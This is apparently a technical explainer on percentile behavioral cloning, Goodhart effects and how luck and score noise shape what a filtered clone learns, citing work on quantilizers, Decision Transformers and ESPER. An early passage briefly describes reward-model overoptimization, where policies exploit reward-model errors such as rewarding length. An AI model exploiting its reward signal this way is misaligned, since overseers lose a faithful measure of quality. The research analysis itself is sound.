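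The paper gives the limiting average skill as 0, but it should be 1. Within the middle group, a player with a skill of 1 needs less luck to reach a very high score than a player with a skill of 0, and with normal noise this advantage becomes decisive as the threshold rises. The counterexample still works. Average skill would grow without limit if all players had the same noise, but it stays bounded when the best players' scores are more accurate, so the filter becomes worse at finding them.

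Kwa and colleagues also offered an explanation for the decline in the gold score. They examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, though one was ambiguous. This suggests, without proving it, that the errors are light-tailed too. Light-tailed errors would not cause a decline if they were independent of true quality, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the two are related, perhaps because answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes have features that people dislike. They acknowledge that the reward models of Gao and colleagues might have had heavy-tailed errors instead.

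### Extremal Goodhart and the limit on harm

Extremal Goodhart, where high scores stop tracking skill, can happen in two ways, according to Manheim and Garrabrant. The score may rest on a simplified model that is accurate only over the range where its makers had data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight in ordinary cases. Or the process that produces the scores may change beyond some point, as when the best totals in a game come from a bug. Gao and colleagues describe an example of the first kind, in which a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving quality.

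When a laboratory filters a fixed collection, the damage has a limit. A filter that keeps a fraction *p* removes some demonstrations and leaves the others unchanged, so each remaining demonstration makes up 1/*p* times as large a share of the data as before. Let *q*(*s*) be the share of demonstration *s* in the original collection and *q*′(*s*) its share after filtering. Then *q*′(*s*) is *q*(*s*)/*p* for a demonstration that passes and 0 for one that doesn't. For any cost *C*(*s*) that is never negative,

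*E*′[*C*] = Σ *q*′(*s*)*C*(*s*) ≤ (1/*p*) Σ *q*(*s*)*C*(*s*) = *E*[*C*]/*p*

A filter that keeps the top 10 percent can therefore raise the average cost at most tenfold. This holds for any relation between score and cost.

If 10 of the laboratory's thousand games exploited the bug and had the highest scores, they would make up 1 percent of the original data, 2 percent of the top half, 10 percent of the top tenth and 100 percent of the top hundredth. Each figure equals the bound. A moderate filter is therefore safe if bad demonstrations are rare in the original data, but at *p* = 0.01 their share can increase up to a hundredfold.

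Jessica Taylor used this reasoning in *Quantilizers* (2016), which proposes a safer way for an AI system to choose its actions. A quantilizer ranks possible actions from a trusted source, such as human behavior, by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction *p*, instead of taking the action with the highest estimated value. This makes any action at most 1/*p* times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so a disastrous action that humans would almost never take remains unlikely.

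Skill can be negative, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly, but a similar argument limits how far average skill can fall. The average skill of the retained games equals the overall average plus Cov(*V*, *K*)/*p*, where *V* is skill and *K* is 1 for a game that passes and 0 for one that fails. The magnitude of a covariance is at most the product of the two variables' standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *K* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The average skill of the retained games can therefore be at most √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations of skill below the overall average. This limit is 3 standard deviations for the top 10 percent and almost 10 for the top 1 percent.

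The quantity under the root, (1 − *p*)/*p*, is the chi-squared divergence between the filtered and original data. It weights outcomes that have become many times more common much more heavily than the KL divergence does. According to a later note under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved a related bound, published at ICLR in 2025. If proxy and true reward have some minimum correlation under the original policy, limiting the chi-squared divergence from that policy limits the gap between the two rewards. The note adds that this may be useful only when the original policy is already capable, since the new policy can't make any outcome enormously more likely.

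Limiting the KL divergence gives no such protection against heavy-tailed errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (Kwa, 2024) extended the earlier analysis to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, without assuming independence. Its proof uses a policy that produces rewards above a very high level *t* with probability about *k*/*t*, for some constant *k*. This raises the average reward by at least about *k*. If the rewards are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence shrinks to zero as *t* grows, even though the policy makes those extreme outcomes vastly more common. A percentile filter can't do this, because it can multiply the frequency of any outcome by at most 1/*p*. Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar limit of *n*, but Gao and colleagues took *n* as high as 60,000.

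The 1/*p* bound covers flaws in individual demonstrations, such as a cheating move or a false statement in an answer. It doesn't cover the loss of something useful, because a filter can remove every example of a rare skill. It also doesn't cover the trained policy, which may make mistakes that appear in none of the demonstrations.

### Is regressional Goodhart a Goodhart effect?

A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that regressional Goodhart doesn't deserve its name, because Goodhart's law is about regularities that collapse under pressure. In the post's basketball example, height predicts ability imperfectly, so choosing the tallest person won't find the best player. But if seven-foot players are still better on average than those who are six foot three, height predicts ability as well among tall people as it did before, so the regularity hasn't collapsed.

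The post suggests two broader definitions that might include the regressional case. One would count any frequent failure to reach a goal through an imperfect proxy. The other, which the post's author prefers, would count only failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes unavoidable. David Manheim replied mainly by referring to his paper with Garrabrant and to later writing.

For normal noise, the objection is correct. Expected skill rises by *h*² points per point of score, both among the top hundred games and among all thousand. The correlation between score and skill does fall, from 0.71 to about 0.38 when *h*² is 0.5 and the filter keeps the top 10 percent, but only because the selected scores cover a narrower range, as anticipated in the post. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relationship between goal and proxy. Their model of the regressional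 case, in which the proxy is the goal plus normal noise, doesn't meet that definition.

The objection assumes that expected skill keeps rising with the score, which independent noise doesn't guarantee. Across the jackpot and ordinary games combined, expected skill peaks at 1.84 at a score of about 2.8, then falls to about 0.2 at a score of 5. Between those scores, a higher score is evidence of lower skill, so the regularity has collapsed in the sense Goodhart's law describes. Noise alone causes this collapse, as in regressional Goodhart, but it appears only at high scores, as in extremal Goodhart, so the two categories overlap when the noise isn't normal.

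## What does a learner copy when the best outcomes came from luck?

Average skill describes the filtered training set, but a clone learns particular actions from it. Take a situation *s*, such as the river bank, and an action *a*, such as wading. Write β(*a* | *s*) for the probability that a demonstrator takes *a* there. With unlimited data, a clone of the demonstrations that score at least *c* will take it with probability

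π(*a* | *s*) = β(*a* | *s*) × P(*U* ≥ *c* | *s*, *a*) / P(*U* ≥ *c* | *s*)

Filtering changes the probability of each action according to Bayes' rule. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) bases its analysis on this rule. An action becomes more probable if a passing score follows it more often than average. The formula doesn't include the action's average score.

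Luck in the task therefore affects a clone differently from a rater's error. Suppose half of the players take a safe route worth 10 points on average, and the other half take a risky route worth 8. If a rater scores both routes with errors that have a standard deviation of 5, the top 12 percent of scores are those above 15, and a clone trained on them takes the safe route 66 percent of the time. If there is no rater and the outcomes themselves vary, with a standard deviation of 1 for the safe route and 5 for the risky one, the top 12 percent are those above 12, and the clone takes the risky route 90 percent of the time.

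More data doesn't help, because these percentages already assume an unlimited supply. A larger collection would let the laboratory use a stricter filter, however. When the rater makes errors, a stricter filter moves the clone further toward the safe route, but when the task involves luck, it moves the clone further toward the risky one.

### A gamble against a certain point

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) reduces the problem to a single choice among three actions. The demonstrators take each action a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. A small gamble pays 1 half of the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. A large gamble offers the biggest prize but averages about −5. A learner that copied all the demonstrations would average (1 − 2.5 − 5)/3, or about −2.17.

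Now keep only the episodes with a return of exactly 1. All of the safe episodes qualify, along with half of the small gambles, so two thirds of the remaining episodes are safe and one third are gambles. The clone copies these proportions and earns

−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17

The learner loses money on average, even though the safe action guarantees the return its demonstrations were selected for. Its training data contains none of the lost gambles, so nothing in the data distinguishes the gamble from the safe action.

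Keeping only the episodes with the highest return is worse. Those episodes are all wins at the large gamble, so the clone always takes that gamble and averages about −5, a loss more than twice as large as with no filter. A percentile filter can't select only the episodes that return exactly 1, because it must keep all higher returns. If the large gamble also wins half of the time, keeping every return of 1 or more produces a clone that averages about −1.38.

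Paster and colleagues studied *return conditioning*, a close relative of percentile cloning. Its best-known form is the Decision Transformer, a neural network that learns to predict a demonstrator's next action from the situation and the return the episode went on to earn. The user then requests a high return. Given a request for a return of 1 in this task, an ideal Decision Transformer acts exactly like the clone that averages −0.17. The researchers trained a real one on 100,000 randomly chosen actions and tried a range of requested returns. Its best average was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs.

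### When half of the successes are lucky

Luck can limit a clone's performance even when every outcome is either a success or a failure. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action succeeds with probability 1 − *ε* and a bad one with probability *ε*, but demonstrators take the good action only a fraction *ε* of the time. If *ε* is 0.1, good actions that succeed make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent of the data, and bad actions that succeed make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent as well. Half of the successes are therefore lucky, so a clone trained on the successes takes each action half of the time. It succeeds 50 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent in the data and 90 percent for the best policy.

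The gap remains even when the task becomes more predictable. As *ε* shrinks, the best policy's success rate approaches 100 percent, but the demonstrators also choose the good action less often. Half the successes therefore still come from the good action, and the clone stays at 50 percent. Conditioning a return-conditioned learner on a different return doesn't help, because the only other return in the data is 0.

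The clone is still much better than the data it came from. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this is no accident. Let *Q* be the chance of success after an action, which varies with the action. The clone takes each action in proportion to its frequency times *Q*, so for a single decision its success rate is

*E*[*Q*²] / *E*[*Q*] = *E*[*Q*] + Var(*Q*) / *E*[*Q*]

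where the averages are over the demonstrators' actions. In the example this is 0.18 + 0.0576/0.18 = 0.5. The added term can't be negative, so an exact clone of the successes never succeeds less often than the demonstrators did. In tasks with many steps, the relative improvement in every situation is at least Var(*Q*)/*E*[*Q*]².

However, the improvement can be tiny. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time and demonstrators use them equally, cloning the successes raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, which is only 1 percent of the gain from always choosing the better action.

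Repeating the procedure works better if each clone collects new data to train the next. In the example with *ε* = 0.1, the first clone takes the good action half the time, so 90 percent of its successes come from good actions. A second clone, trained on those, succeeds 82 percent of the time, and a third 89 percent. A bad action rarely succeeds several rounds in a row, as with the simulated firms that drew new luck every round.

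### Thresholds that favor volatile actions

Russo's guarantee covers only the event used for selection, so it doesn't contradict the gambling task, where cloning the episodes that returned 1 lost money. The clone returns 1 in 83 percent of episodes, up from half in the data, but selecting on that return ignores how much the failures lose.

The same problem arises whenever a laboratory turns graded returns into pass or fail. One remedy with a guarantee is to rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and keep each demonstration with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the earlier video game, where the safe route always scored 10 and the gamble scored 30 one time in five, this rule keeps a third of the safe games and a fifth of the gambles. The clone then takes the safe route 62.5 percent of the time and averages 8.5 points, compared with 8 with no filter and 6 when the filter keeps only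 the top tenth.

A moderate hard threshold can beat this rule. Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 slot-machine arms that demonstrators pull equally often. One special arm usually pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but most of their payouts are near 0 or 1. In the following figures, all 99 arms have a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, the middle of the range that Russo uses.

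| Retained fraction | Lowest payout kept | How often the clone pulls the special arm | Clone's average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| 27% | 0.84 | 3.1% | 0.512 |
| 11% | 0.97 | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| 6% | 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

Keeping payouts with probability proportional to their size would raise the special arm's share to only 1.8 percent, less than the moderate thresholds do. A threshold above 0.97 does harm, because a volatile arm is then more likely to pass than the reliable one. The differences in average payout are small because 99 of the arms are equally good. The example is stylized, and Russo's paper contains no experiments with trained networks.

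The harm can be much larger. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 1 − *ε*, a gamble gives 1 with probability *ε* and 0 otherwise, and demonstrators use both equally. With *ε* at 0.1, the top 5 percent of episodes are all winning gambles, and a clone of them averages 0.1. The top 55 percent also include every safe episode, and a clone of this set averages 0.83. A clone of all the data averages 0.5, so the looser filter improves on no filtering, while the stricter one does worse because it excludes the safe episodes.

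### A bound on the shortfall

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far return conditioning can fall short of the return it is asked for. It assumes unlimited data and a learner that can represent any policy:

*f* − *J* ≤ *ε*(1/*α* + 2)*H*²

- *f* is the requested return, averaged over starting situations. After each step, the learner subtracts the reward just collected from its target.
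- *J* is the return that the learner earns on average.
- *ε* is the largest probability, for any situation and action, that the reward or the next situation differs from what a fixed rule predicts. It is zero in a task without chance, although starting situations may still vary.
- *α* is the smallest probability, for any starting situation, that an episode in the data earns exactly the requested return.
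- *H* is the number of steps in an episode. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds *H*.

A chance event can happen at any of the *H* steps and can reduce the return by up to *H* points, so the bound includes a factor of *H*². The 1/*α* term appears because selecting a return that only a fraction *α* of episodes earned can make lucky episodes up to 1/*α* times as common, much as a percentile filter can multiply the share of any demonstration by up to 1/*p*. In the example where half of the successes are lucky, *H* is 1, *α* is 0.18 and *ε* is 0.1, so the bound is 0.76. The actual shortfall is 0.5, because the learner targets a return of 1 and gets 0.5. If *ε* is zero, the bound is also zero, and a learner that targets the best achievable return gets it, as long as the data contain that return.

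A separate theorem covers percentile cloning. It replaces the requested return with the lowest return that passes the filter, *g*, and its form is otherwise the same:

*g* − *J* ≤ *ε*(1/*α*ₚ + 2)*H*²

In the main text, *α*ₚ is the smallest probability of passing the filter from any situation. The appendix, which contains the theorem, instead defines it as the smallest probability of any starting situation among the episodes that pass. The appendix's definition can't be right, because with only one starting situation that probability is always 1, and the bound in the example above would be 0.3, less than the actual shortfall of 0.5. The proof divides by the probability of passing, as in the main text.

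If every episode starts in the same situation, *α*ₚ in the proof equals the retained fraction *p*. Suppose an episode has 10 steps and a maximum return of 10, and a random event affects one step in a thousand. For the top 10 percent, the clone's average return is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points below the filter's threshold. For the top 1 percent, the figure is 10.2 points, which exceeds the maximum return, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. These are worst-case bounds, and a clone may do far better.

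Stricter filtering also leaves fewer episodes to learn from. The theorem's error bound for finite data includes a term that shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so keeping a tenth of the data makes that term about 1.8 times as large. Return conditioning trains on every episode, so it may learn something useful from the low-scoring ones, but it has to learn a more complicated policy.

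### Luck in the demonstrator's choices

Demonstrators can also get lucky in their own choices. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the task itself involves no chance. A player who acts at random first chooses one of two branches with equal probability. On the better branch, the player picks an action worth 1 point a tenth of the time. On the worse branch, the player picks an action worth half a point half of the time. A return of 2 requires either two 1-point actions on the better branch, with a relative chance of 0.1² = 0.01, or four half-point actions on the worse branch, with a relative chance of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. About 86 percent of the episodes with a return of 2 therefore began on the worse branch.

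A learner can identify the better branch only from returns above *H*/2, which the worse branch cannot produce. These returns occur with a probability of at most 0.5 × 10^(−*H*/2), or one episode in 20 billion when *H* is 20. More data would eventually solve the problem in this case, but no laboratory could collect enough. Methods based on dynamic programming need only enough examples of the individual steps, because they estimate the value of each step and combine the estimates.

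Luck also affects which situations appear in the training data. If a strong current sweeps away half of the players who wade across the river, few of those swept away will finish with a top score. The successful recordings will then mostly show calm crossings, and the clone will have few examples of what to do when the current sweeps it away. Russo writes that a clone imitates the actions in successful episodes but "cannot re-create the luck." How well it predicts actions in the selected recordings may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will perform the task.

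This mismatch disappears when the current situation and the action fully determine the next situation. Writing text is such a case, since adding a given word to a given sentence always produces the same longer sentence. A conversation is different, because the other person's reply is uncertain.

### Scoring behavior by its average return

Paster and colleagues proposed ESPER, which replaces each episode's return with the average return of episodes with similar behavior. In the gambling task, it groups episodes by action. All large gambles, won or lost, score about −5, all small gambles score −2.5, and all safe episodes score 1. A learner conditioned on a score of 1 then always takes the safe action.

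Grouping is harder in longer tasks, where two players who follow the same strategy may end up in quite different positions. ESPER does it in three steps:

1. One neural network assigns each episode to a group, while a second tries to predict the next situation from the past situations, the actions and the group. The training rewards the first network if the group helps to predict the demonstrator's actions and penalizes it if the group helps to predict the next situation. The groups should then carry information about behavior but not about luck.
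2. A third network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average, as a Decision Transformer does from the actual return.

According to the theory behind the first step, a learner can reach a requested outcome every time only if knowing that an episode had this outcome does not improve predictions of the next situation from the history so far. A return of 1 fails this test in the gambling task, because it reveals that the gamble will win. The theorem covers only learners with a memory of the whole episode. An earlier draft applied it to learners that see only the current situation, but other researchers supplied a counterexample. The paper reports that these memoryless learners still work well in practice.

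They compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which deliberately gives low estimates of the average return of actions. Two of the three tasks were games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20 percent chance of failing to block the rightmost column when it should. Half of the data came from a nearly perfect player and half from one who only stacked pieces in that column. In a shortened version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, players won by making a tile worth 128. The data came from a trained expert and a player who moved at random.

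| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Each figure is the best average return over the settings tried, and the highest possible average is 1. A loss in Connect Four counts as −1, and a failure in 2048 counts as 0. The Decision Transformer's 0.80 in Connect Four is doubtful because the paper's text reports that return conditioning never averaged more than 0.2 in this game, and a simpler network trained the same way scored 0.24. ESPER's average is higher whichever figure is correct.

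In 2048, increasing the data from 5 percent of the collection to all 5 million steps left the Decision Transformer's performance unchanged, while ESPER came closer to its target returns. Across various training settings in the gambling task, ESPER did worse when its groups helped to predict the next situation, as the theory implies.

ESPER's advantage over the Decision Transformer is convincing because both used the same network and training code and differed only in the return they learned from. The comparison with CQL is weaker because ESPER's main settings were tuned for each task, while CQL ran with its default implementation. All results come from three training runs per method. ESPER needs a good model of how situations change, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to their settings. None of these experiments tested percentile cloning, although the same selection of lucky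 episodes should affect it.

A later method, *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), averages out the luck differently. It conditions on an action's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action's average return is than the usual return in that situation.

Standard benchmarks rarely reveal this weakness. Paster and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for learning from recordings, including simulated robots and Atari games, involve little or no chance. On nine collections of simulated robot movements, ESPER scored higher than the Decision Transformer on four and lower on five. When nothing is random, each episode can form its own group, and the group's average is then that episode's return.

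## Which percentile works best in percentile behavioral cloning?

No single percentile works best. In published experiments, the best choice ranges from the top 10 percent of demonstrations to all of them. Strict filtering helps most when the demonstrations come from both good and bad policies and include enough good behavior to learn from. It makes little difference when a single policy produced all the data, and it can seriously hurt performance when it leaves only a few demonstrations.

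### The Decision Transformer sweeps

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced percentile cloning to test whether their own method did more than imitate the best part of the data. Their network trains on every episode together with its return. For percentile cloning, they sorted the episodes by return, kept the top 10, 25, 40 or 100 percent of the timesteps, and cloned those.

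They first tried this on continuous-control tasks, in which a policy moves a simulated robot's joints. The data for three walking robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, came from D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded behavior. They generated similar data themselves for a fourth robot, Reacher. Each robot had two collections. The "medium" collection came from one policy that scored about a third as well as an expert. The "medium-replay" collection recorded an agent as it learned to reach that level, so it mixed many policies, most of them worse. The table gives average scores over the four robots, on a scale where 100 matches an expert.

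| Retained fraction | Medium (one policy) | Medium-replay (many policies) | All eight collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.7 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| 25% | 59.5 | 45.9 | 52.7 |
| 40% | 61.4 | 37.5 | 49.4 |
| 100% | 60.7 | 18.6 | 39.5 |

Stricter filtering raised the overall average at every step, but the whole gain came from the mixed collections. On the medium collections, the four settings differed by less than 2 points and showed no consistent trend.

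The mixed collections also differed from one another. For HalfCheetah, dropping the worst 60 percent raised the score from 4.3 to 41.1, and stricter filters added nothing. Hopper's score rose from 27.6 with all the data to 31.0, 58.6 and 70.6 as the filter tightened to the top 10 percent. The sweep stopped there, so it is unknown whether Hopper would have improved further at 5 percent.

The Decision Transformer did slightly worse than cloning the top 10 percent. Its scores on the eight collections average 54.9, although the paper reports an average of 56.1.

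The order reversed on Atari video games. The data were 1 percent of the experience a learning agent had accumulated, or 500,000 steps per game. A score of 100 matches a professional player's.

| Game | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

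Using all the data gave the highest average over three training runs in every game, but some of these averages are very imprecise. In Breakout, the standard deviation between runs was 67.5 for the top 40 percent and 61.7 for all the data, so it is uncertain which setting is better. The gap between the top 10 percent and all the data is much clearer in Breakout and Pong.

Chen and colleagues concluded that percentile cloning is weak when data are scarce. That is probably right, but the number of steps alone can't explain the reversal. The medium-replay collections had only about 25,000 to 400,000 steps, so their top tenth had at most about 40,000, while the top tenth of the Atari data had 50,000. An Atari policy has to learn from images, whereas a simulated robot's policy receives a short list of positions and speeds. Fifty thousand steps can therefore be too few for Breakout even though fewer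 are plenty for Hopper.

A third experiment varied the size of the dataset. In Key-to-Door, a player must pick up a key in one room and reach a door two rooms later. The demonstrators moved at random and succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. Cloning all their episodes gave a success rate of about 1.5 percent. Cloning only the successful ones gave 69.9 percent with a dataset of 1,000 episodes (about 31 expected successes) and 95.1 percent with 10,000. The filter kept about the same fraction of episodes both times, but the larger dataset left about ten times as many successes to learn from.

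### Mixed and single-policy collections

Two later papers repeated the comparison between the top 10 percent and all the data on the walking robots. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022), which presents a library of standard implementations, used four training runs per result. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) used five runs and moved each episode's whole return to its last step, which doesn't affect cloning. Both also tested "medium-expert" collections, which combine equal amounts of data from a medium policy and an expert. Each cell below gives the average score with all the data, then with the top 10 percent.

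| Collection | Chen and colleagues | Tarasov and colleagues | Omori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61.4 → 62.5 | 53.0 → 55.1 | 53.9 → 60.8 |
| Medium-replay | 22.9 → 60.6 | 29.1 → 49.5 | 14.6 → 69.4 |
| Medium-expert | not tested | 69.1 → 103.3 | 47.7 → 104.6 |

In the 2025 results, as in the early ones, filtering helps more on mixed collections, where it adds 20 to 57 points to the average, than on single-policy ones, where it adds 1 to 7. The largest gain on medium data comes entirely from Walker, where the standard deviations between runs were about 10 points. Filtering slightly lowered Hopper's score in the same experiment.

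The reason is how much skill varies within each collection. In a medium-expert collection, a filter that keeps the top 10 percent can discard nearly all of the weaker policy's episodes. In a medium collection, one policy produced every episode, and returns differ only because of the starting position and the policy's random choices, so filtering gains little. Discarding nine tenths of the data also does little harm, because the collection contains a million steps.

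Filtering also didn't help on expert data from a single policy. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on four tasks for a simulated robot hand. Keeping only the top 10 percent of recordings lowered the average score from 112.3 to 109.7, improving the score in one task and reducing it in three.

The size of the gain on mixed data is less certain than its direction, because results for unfiltered cloning vary widely between implementations. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, unfiltered cloning scored 4.3 in the 2021 sweep, 9.8 in the 2025 experiment and 35.7 in the 2022 library. Filtering raised the first two scores to about 41 but lowered the third to 23.6. The unfiltered clone in the 2021 sweep barely learned anything, so the 36-point gain there may be due as much to how the researchers trained that clone as to the filter.

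Results are similar when recordings are scored only as successes or failures. Omori and colleagues also used recordings from Robomimic, a benchmark for robot arms, made by copies of one agent saved at different stages of training. Cloning only the successes raised the success rate from 46 to 94 percent when the arm had to lift a cube, and from 45 to 84 percent when it had to move a can. Successes apparently made up 16 percent of the recordings in the first task (244 of 1,500) and 18 percent in the second (716 of 3,900).

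The discarded recordings may still have some value for a learner that is trained with their scores. When the same researchers trained a Decision Transformer on only the top 10 percent of the walking data, its average score fell from 75.4 to 72.9. They took this as a sign that the network also learns from poor episodes. But the difference is small, and the filtered version did slightly better on the Robomimic tasks.

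### Small or uniformly good collections

Filtering did the clearest harm with human demonstrations. One D4RL collection for the robot hand contains recordings of people turning a pen to a target position. Tarasov and colleagues found that the score fell from 71.0 with all the data to 27.0 with the top 10 percent. According to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the collection has only 25 recordings, so the filter leaves two or three. Even if those were the best ones, they could cover only a few starting positions and ways of recovering from a slip.

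Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, ran one of the few sweeps on a physical robot. Their robot arm had four tasks: reaching a position, sliding a glass lid across a table, lifting the lid, and picking it up and placing it on a chopping board. A hand-written program supplied roughly 3,000 recordings. To check that these were good enough for cloning, the researchers tried removing the worst of them.

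| Task | Retained fraction | Recordings kept | Filtered score | Score with all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 90% | 900 | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |
| Slide | 90% | 657 | 0.66 ± 0.15 | 0.68 ± 0.15 |
| Lift | 90% | 554 | 0.78 ± 0.16 | 0.82 ± 0.18 |
| Pick and place | 90% | 548 | 0.79 ± 0.20 | 0.82 ± 0.19 |
| Pick and place | 70% | 426 | 0.79 ± 0.29 | 0.82 ± 0.19 |
| Pick and place | 50% | 304 | 0.72 ± 0.22 | 0.82 ± 0.19 |

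Training on the full data gave the highest average score in every task, but the evidence is weak. The ± figures are standard deviations between attempts. Each filtered policy made 12 attempts, while the full-data scores combine 36 attempts by three separately trained policies. If we treat the attempts as independent, the largest gap, between 0.72 and 0.82 in pick-and-place, is about 1.4 standard errors, and none of the six gaps reaches two standard errors.

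These recordings also included few poor demonstrations for a filter to remove. In the three simpler tasks, 90 percent of them completed the task with a good score. Scores measure skill less reliably when skill varies less, so differences among mostly successful recordings may be due more to noise than differences within a replay collection are. The researchers calculated rewards from positions tracked by camera and scored each recording by its highest reward at any moment, so a single tracking error could move a recording up the ranking.

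Light, Liu and Hu (2024), in *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried the four usual percentiles on Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. One expert policy per game supplied 100 episodes. On levels from the training set, the best setting was the top 40 percent in two games and all the data in the third. On new levels, it was the top 10 percent in one game, the top 40 percent in another and all the data in the remaining one. The average scores rarely differed by much, and the standard deviations were larger than the averages.

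We can learn little about filtering from this experiment, because all the clones played badly. In Starpilot, a shooting game, they scored about 2 points on the training levels, compared with the expert's 29. The clones had fewer than 7,000 parameters while the expert had over 600,000, so better data may not have helped them much.

In the Procgen data, "the top 10 percent" depends on whether one counts episodes or steps. The ten best Bigfish episodes contained 19 percent of the steps, presumably because successful players survive longer, while the ten best Jumper episodes contained only 8 percent. The 2021 sweep counted steps, so its filter would have kept fewer than ten of these Bigfish episodes and more than ten of the Jumper ones.

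### A model of the trade-off

A simple formula can reproduce most of this pattern. It is only an illustration, and its constants don't come from any of these experiments. Suppose that skill and noise are normal and independent, and that the value of a clone trained on the top fraction *p* of *N* demonstrations is

value = *h* · *i*(*p*) − *c*/√(*pN*)

The value is measured in standard deviations of skill from the collection's average. The first term is the average skill of the selected demonstrations, which depends on the reliability *h*² and the selection intensity *i*(*p*). The second term is the loss from learning from only *pN* demonstrations. The constant *c* is larger for tasks that are harder to learn. With *c* = 10, a clone trained on 100 demonstrations performs one standard deviation below the average skill in its training data.

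| Retained fraction | *N* = 1,000, *h*² = 1 | *N* = 1,000, *h*² = 0.25 | *N* = 100,000, *h*² = 1 | *N* = 100,000, *h*² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.00 | 1.21 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.75 | −0.12 | 1.65 | 0.78 |
| 1% | −0.50 | −1.83 | 2.35 | 1.02 |

With 1,000 demonstrations, the best filter keeps about 11 percent (110 demonstrations) if the score is perfect and about 27 percent (270) if its reliability is 0.25. With 100,000 demonstrations, it keeps about 0.3 percent (280) and 0.9 percent (890) in the same two cases. The best filter therefore keeps only about three times as many demonstrations from a collection a hundred times as large.

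To find the best fraction, set the derivative of the value to zero. Since *i*(*p*) = φ(*z*)/*p* and the derivative of φ(*z*) with respect to *p* is *z*, the derivative of *i* is −(*i* − *z*)/*p*. The best fraction therefore satisfies

*h*(*i*(*p*) − *z*) = *c* / (2√(*pN*))

The left side is the gap in expected skill between the average selected demonstration and one that just passes the filter. The right side is half the loss from limited data. If the left side is smaller, the laboratory should loosen the filter, because the benefit of the extra data outweighs the drop in average skill.

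Dividing both sides by *h* shows that the best fraction depends only on *h*²*N*/*c*². A score with a reliability of 0.25 therefore has the same best percentile as a perfect score with a quarter as many demonstrations. When the score is noisier, it is better to keep a larger fraction of the demonstrations, because noise reduces the benefit of selection but not the need for data.

The experiments fit this account reasonably well. Learning from images makes *c* large, so loose filters work better on Atari. In a single-policy collection, *c* is also large in the model's units, because the standard deviation of skill is so small. A loose filter is therefore best there too, though the choice hardly matters if the collection has a million steps. With 25 recordings of people turning a pen, *N* is too small for a strict filter.

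In the model, the exact percentile often matters little. With 1,000 demonstrations and a perfect score, keeping any fraction between 5 and 25 percent comes within 0.12 standard deviations of the best value. But keeping only 1 percent, or ten demonstrations, is worse than keeping all of them.

The formula is unrealistic in several ways. It assumes a square root, whereas the error bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues has a fourth root. Under the model, it is always best to discard at least a few demonstrations, because the worst values of a normal distribution are extremely bad. In real collections, even the worst recording may be useful, as it may have been for the robot arm. The model also assumes that noise is unrelated to behavior, so it doesn't account for the risky actions that a strict filter favors in games of chance.

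### Benchmarks with little luck

The sweeps show how the best percentile depends on the mix of policies and the amount of data, but they can't show how luck affects it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that none of the D4RL tasks they used has random dynamics, so a high return is good evidence of good actions.

Some episodes still do well by accident, as in Key-to-Door, where the players moved at random. But the luck was in the players' actions, which a clone can copy, unlike a lucky deal of cards.

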